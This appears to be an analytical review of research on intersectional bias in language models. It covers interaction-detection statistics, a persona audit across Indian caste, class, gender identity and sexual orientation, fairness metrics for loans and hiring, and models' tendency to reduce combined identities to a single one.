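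Even without interactions, this distance will rarely be exactly zero, so the researchers need to know how large it gets by chance. Earlier audits often shuffled the identity labels among the personas and repeated the calculation. Shuffling removes every effect of identity, including the separate ones, so it only tests whether identity matters at all. Rahul and colleagues instead keep each persona's predicted answers and randomly reverse the signs of the residuals, which removes the interaction but preserves the separate effects. For example, if four personas who share two identities each have a residual of +2, their average residual is +2, but reversing two of the signs brings it to 0.

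They test 738 pairs of identities, so a 5% error rate for each pair would produce about 37 false alarms. They therefore generate 2,000 such datasets, record the most extreme pair in each, and flag a pair in the real data only if it is more extreme than 95% of those recorded. They call the whole procedure ADDIS.

The researchers compared the methods on 150 datasets built to contain no interactions. The old rule with shuffled labels flagged an average of 66.1 pairs per dataset, all of them false, while ADDIS flagged 0.09. Keeping the old rule but replacing the shuffling also solved the false-alarm problem. But when the researchers planted interactions in the data, this repaired version found only 32% of them, compared with 84% for ADDIS. It found none of the small interactions at a right angle to the sum, while ADDIS found 53%.

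The 84% is somewhat inflated, because the planted pattern copied interactions that ADDIS had already found in real answers. ADDIS also does worse when an interaction affects only one question. In that case it found 53%, while regressions that test each question separately found at least 97%, but with many more false alarms.

Rounding is a more serious problem. Suppose a persona's underlying score is 2.2 and each of two identities adds 0.2. Either identity alone gives 2.4, which a model rounds to 2, but the two together give 2.6, which it rounds to 3. The table shows how the methods performed on rounded answers, including MAIHDA, which Evans and colleagues teach for health research. Precision is the share of flagged pairs that were correct.

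| Method | Datasets with a false alarm | Planted interactions found | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADDIS | 20% | 78% | 0.72 |
| Separate regressions, robust errors | 99% | 59% | 0.20 |
| MAIHDA | 97% | 76% | 0.28 |
| PERMANOVA | 73% | 73% | 0.02 |

The 20% figure excludes pairs in which rounding alone creates a detectable interaction. If those pairs count as false alarms, as the researchers' registered plan literally required, the figure for ADDIS is 40%. In further tests that copied the real audit more closely, this figure ranged from 18% to 100%. Real answers are whole numbers, so a single flagged pair in a single model is weak evidence.

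### Ten thousand Indian personas

Rahul and colleagues then generated 10,000 fictional Indians and placed each in one of 50 everyday scenes. In one scene, a young woman is waiting for a ferry, and other sentences mention her caste, class, religion and sexual orientation. The researchers assigned these attributes almost independently, although religion had to be compatible with caste. Thirteen open models with up to 24 billion parameters, along with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, answered 82 questions measuring each persona's personality, empathy, anxiety and depression. For example, they rated how far they agreed that "This person is the life of the party".

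On the nine trait scores, ADDIS flagged an average of 22 of the 738 pairs (3.0%) in the open models, while the old rule with shuffled labels flagged 52 (7.1%). Only about nine pairs per model appeared on both lists. The old rule flagged fewer pairs in these real answers than in the artificial data with no interactions.

Combinations of gender identity and sexual orientation made up less than 2% of the tested pairs but a third of the flagged interactions. Two of these combinations, transgender people described as queer and transgender people described as heterosexual, showed an interaction in all 13 open models. Queer men showed one in 12 models, but this was mostly a side effect of the result for queer transgender people. An additive model that fits one unusual combination badly will also fit combinations that share an identity with it badly. When the researchers accounted for queer transgender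 people, the result for queer men remained significant in only four models.

The models typically rated queer transgender people as more extraverted, more agreeable and less anxious than predicted from the two labels. One possible reason is that the labels overlap in meaning, so a model that has already adjusted its answer for "transgender" changes it less for "queer". The differences from the predictions were small, and the typical one for anxiety was 0.28 points on a scale from 0 to 21.

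The direction also depended on the wording of the prompts. Of twelve models tested with the original wording and two rewordings, seven rated queer transgender people as significantly less anxious than the sum predicted under the original wording, five did under one rewording, and only one did under the other. Most models still showed interactions between gender identity and orientation, but the direction differed. Other flagged pairs were less stable, and only about half reappeared when five of the models answered questions about 5,000 new personas. In nearly every model, the choice of scene affected the answers more than any identity did.

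Caste was hard to study in this way because many combinations of caste and class had fewer than 50 personas. The researchers therefore created four versions of individual personas, changing two labels and keeping the scene and all other attributes the same. This let them calculate the interaction within each persona. As a baseline, they used two small changes that they didn't expect to interact, from adult to senior citizen and from middle class to upper middle class.

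| Labels changed | Typical size of interaction | Open models where it clearly exceeded the yardstick |
|---|---|---|
| Man to transgender person, heterosexual to queer | 2.36 | 13 of 13 |
| Man to woman, heterosexual to queer | 0.68 | 5 of 13 |
| Brahmin to Dalit, rich to poor working class | 2.10 | 12 of 13 |
| Adult to senior citizen, middle to upper middle class | 0.47 | (yardstick) |

Brahmins are at the top of the traditional caste hierarchy, and Dalits are below it. The models generally rated poor Dalits as more conscientious, but less extraverted and less neurotic, than the separate effects of caste and class predicted. They may still have rated poor Dalits as less conscientious than rich Brahmins, because a positive interaction may offset only part of two negative effects. The direction of the results for anxiety and depression varied between models.

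The experiment gives good evidence that these models don't always add up identities, at least on the scale of their answers. But none of the questions required them to make a decision.

### Fairness metrics and hiring

Programmers who build systems for decisions such as loans often measure intersectional fairness by comparing outcomes across all combined groups. Kanubala and Valera (2025), in *On the Misalignment Between Legal Notions and Statistical Metrics of Intersectional Fairness*, tested several such metrics on simulated loan applications. The simulations could include a penalty for gender, a penalty for race, an interaction between them, or all three. The metrics responded more strongly to separate penalties that added up than to an interaction alone. Smoothed differential fairness, a metric designed for intersectional fairness, couldn't distinguish between these two cases.

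Simple approval rates show why, if we use the largest gap between any two groups as the metric:

| Simulated bias | White man | White woman | Black man | Black woman | Largest gap | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two separate penalties | 80% | 70% | 70% | 60% | 20 | 0 |
| Interaction alone | 80% | 80% | 80% | 70% | 10 | −10 |
| Opposite effects that cancel on average | 40% | 60% | 60% | 40% | 20 | −40 |

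The largest gap is the same in the first and third rows, although only the third has an interaction.

Kanubala and Valera define purely intersectional discrimination as an interaction with no average difference by gender or by race. Only the third row fits that definition. An interaction term that affects only Black women, as in the second row, also lowers the averages for women and for Black people. If their simulation coded gender and race as 0 and 1, its "intersectional" setting would have included these average differences. It would also have changed outcomes for one group in four, while a gender penalty changes them for half the applicants, and this difference would partly explain a weaker response from the metrics.

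Kanubala and Valera's real example has a similar gap. In a 2020 hiring experiment by Weichselbaumer, employers invited women with Turkish names to fewer interviews than women with German names, and invited those who also wore a headscarf to fewer still. Kanubala and Valera take this as evidence that ethnicity and religion were inseparable, but separate penalties for the name and the headscarf would produce the same order. To calculate an interaction, we would also need the result for women with German names who wore a headscarf.

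Audits of language models in hiring also have to choose a baseline. Rahul and colleagues cite an audit of disability bias in hiring scenarios by Phutane and colleagues, which tests whether adding a second identity moves the answers further than the first one did. On the artificial data without interactions, this test wrongly found an interaction every time. The audit still found disparities, but they may be only the sum of each identity's separate effect. Armstrong and colleagues, who audited GPT for racial and gender bias in hiring in 2024, came closer to the right test by fitting an interaction term for one outcome at a time.

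Such a test needs many decisions. Suppose a model recommends about half of all candidates, and an auditor gives it separate CVs for white men, white women, Black men and Black women. With n decisions per group, the standard error of the interaction is about 1/√n. An 80% chance of detecting an interaction of 5 percentage points requires about 3,100 decisions per group, or 12,500 in total. Showing the same CVs with all four kinds of name would reduce the number needed. An auditor can collect this many decisions from a language model, whereas records of past decisions about real people often contain too few members of a combined group. *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (2024) addresses the uncertainty that small groups create in fairness metrics.

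### When a model imitates someone with two identities

Companies and researchers also ask language models to answer surveys as members of a combined group, such as Black Republicans, of whom a large American survey may contain only about 30. In *Large language models simulate intersectional synthetic identities*, Rennard and Xypolopoulos (2026) tested whether models use both attributes. They took questions from 15 Pew Research Center surveys from 2017 to 2021 and told eight models to distribute 1,000 imaginary respondents across the possible answers. The respondents had one, two or three specified attributes, such as race, religion, party or income. The researchers then compared the results with the real answers of every group with those attributes that had at least 20 members in a survey.

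The researchers used the models' errors to infer which identities the models were using. Suppose a model overstates how much Black people worry about crime and understates how many Republicans worry a little. If it uses both identities when judging Black Republicans, its answers should contain both errors. If it uses only race, they should contain only the first. For each pair of identities and each question, the researchers used cosine similarity to compare the model's error for the pair with each separate error and with the sum of the two.

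In GPT-4o-mini, one identity alone matched the pair better than the sum in 78.4% of cases. The other models ranged from 75.3 to 81.2%, and two released in 2026, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, were at 79.1 and 77.8%. These percentages are hard to read by themselves, because the better of two candidates will often win by luck. The researchers therefore simulated models whose behaviour they knew. A single identity won 40.3% of the time when the errors truly added up, and 84.3% when the model truly used only one. On a scale from 0 for perfect addition to 1 for complete reliance on one identity, GPT-4o-mini scores:

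(78.4 − 40.3) / (84.3 − 40.3) = 0.87

With three identities, the full sum gave the best match in only 8 to 10% of cases, compared with the roughly 67% expected if GPT-4o-mini had combined all three. Asking models to reason step by step or to integrate both identities did not help.

Real people's opinions were close to additive. The researchers measured how far each group's answers differed from the national average, then tested whether the sum of two groups' differences predicted the combined group's answers better than the more accurate of the two differences alone. The sum did better in 44.4% of cases, close to the 49.3% that sampling noise would allow even if opinions were perfectly additive. For GPT-4o-mini, the sum did better in 9.3% of cases, and the corresponding limit was 29.7%.

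Another of Rennard and Xypolopoulos's comparisons is less convincing. They estimated how much weight each identity received and found a total of 1.83 for people but only 0.98 for models, which they interpret as models having a budget of one identity. But the human figure is based on differences between groups, and the model figure on errors. A model that combined identities perfectly but always overstated the share of "don't know" answers by 10 points would have an error of 10 for Black people, 10 for Republicans and 10 for Black Republicans. Its weights would add up to 1 even though it used both identities. Rennard and Xypolopoulos found that errors of this general kind were large. After they corrected their main comparison for these errors, the models still scored 0.80 to 0.95 on the scale from addition to a single identity, so the main finding doesn't depend on the weights.

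The models also dropped the wrong identities. Race and religion often had the largest effects on real opinions, but the models kept race 9.5 percentage points less often than those effects warranted and religion 5 points less often, while keeping gender 12.5 points more often. GPT-4o-mini was especially likely to drop Black, Hispanic, Asian, Jewish and atheist identities, but it kept "white" too often. Llama 3.1 8B already neglected race before it was trained as an assistant, so assistant training can't be the main cause in this model.

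This resembles the psychological account in which people perceive others through one social category at a time. The situation affects which category people use, but the models neglected race on all 15 topics, including a survey about racial issues.

Measurements inside the models also suggest that personas become less distinct from one another as they gain attributes. Bhattacharyya, Singla and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?*, gave models personas with more and more attributes and recorded the activations in the last layer while the models answered questions. In a Qwen model with 72 billion parameters, the average distance between two personas fell from 14.4, when they had only an age and a gender, to less than 6 for the most detailed descriptions. If each new attribute simply added its own shift, the distances should have stayed the same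 or grown. In a marketing task, the simple personas also predicted people's behaviour more accurately (62%, compared with 51 to 53% for detailed customer profiles).

These results don't necessarily contradict the Indian audit, even though 97% of its pairs showed no detectable departure from the sum. Every persona in that audit had six attributes. If religion affects a model's judgement only when the prompt includes little else about a person, it will have almost no effect on any of those personas, and a sum that includes an effect near zero will fit well. Rennard and Xypolopoulos could see the effect of religion disappear because they measured it alone before adding another identity, which an audit that always describes people in full can't do.

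### Context and labels

The situation can also change which identity matters. Yanaka and colleagues built inter-JBBQ, a Japanese benchmark about renting, the marriage market, academic research and everyday manners. As in BBQ, the model must choose which of two people did something, both with and without enough information to answer. Sociologists helped choose situations where people in Japan commonly experience small slights.

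In December 2024, GPT-4o correctly declined to choose a person in 99.9% of the questions that the text didn't answer. When the text did contain the answer, it was right only 58% of the time, possibly because it tended to avoid naming anyone. The Japanese model Swallow named someone more often. In one question about doctoral study in the humanities, two of its four versions picked the woman over the man. Those two versions picked the man when both people were American, and the woman again when both were American and earned five million yen a year.

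An additive model can't produce such reversals. If both people are American, nationality has the same effect on each, so the preference between the woman and the man shouldn't change. Reliable reversals would therefore be evidence of an interaction, but these come from single answers, and Yanaka and colleagues acknowledge that they have too few questions per combination for statistical analysis. Small changes in wording could also have caused the reversals.

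Most of these audits also state identities, while a model in everyday use may have to infer them from a name or a life story. Shafiei, Li and Tsvetkov (2026), in *Moral Safety in LLMs*, gave models 100 everyday moral dilemmas about people whose gender and race were either stated or hidden in a logic puzzle. Averaged over models and groups, adding a person's identity turned the decision against them 4.4 percentage points more often when the identity was hidden in a puzzle than when it was stated. Decisions in the person's favour rose by only 0.9 points. The shift remained when the researchers counted only puzzles the models had solved.

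People of every gender and race did worse on average in the puzzle condition, so the effect was not specific to particular groups. It may instead reflect a general change in how models decide after solving a puzzle, though GPT-4o moved in the opposite direction. Still, the ranking of models by fairness changed with the format. An interaction between two stated labels may also not appear when a CV only implies them.

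### Copying, flattening or inventing

People's overall evaluations of combined groups often fit a weighted sum of their evaluations of each identity, while their stereotypes depart from such a sum more often. Models could copy these departures, miss them by ignoring one identity, or produce others that people don't share. There is some evidence that the early embeddings copied them, since they linked "female" with white women and "Black" with men, as American students did when listing stereotypes.

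The evidence for flattening is stronger, but it concerns how well models imitate members of a group. Rennard and Xypolopoulos compared models' output with what members of a group say about politics, religion or the economy, not with what others think of that group. A model could imitate Black Republicans badly and still reproduce common stereotypes about them.

It is unknown whether models invent interactions. Rahul and colleagues did not put their questions to people, which they name as a task for future research. The psychological experiments can't provide the missing comparison, because nearly all of them concern race and gender in the United States, while the audit concerned caste, class and gender identity in India. Some effects reversed when the wording changed, which suggests that at least part of what the models do does not reflect any stable stereotype.

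A language model's stereotypes could be compared directly with those in Gans and colleagues' survey about older women. A researcher could ask the model many times for five words that most Americans associate with each group, and count the answers. A model that matches people's answers should use "slow" often for old women but rarely for old Black women, and "religious" often only for old Black women. If its answers depend only on age, it should also use "slow" often for old Black women, and if they depend only on race, it should use neither word often. Any words it often uses for old Black women that appear neither in the survey nor in its own lists for the constituent groups may be stereotypes the model invented. The researcher would have to repeat the test with several wordings, and check that the model wasn't reproducing published lists from its training text.
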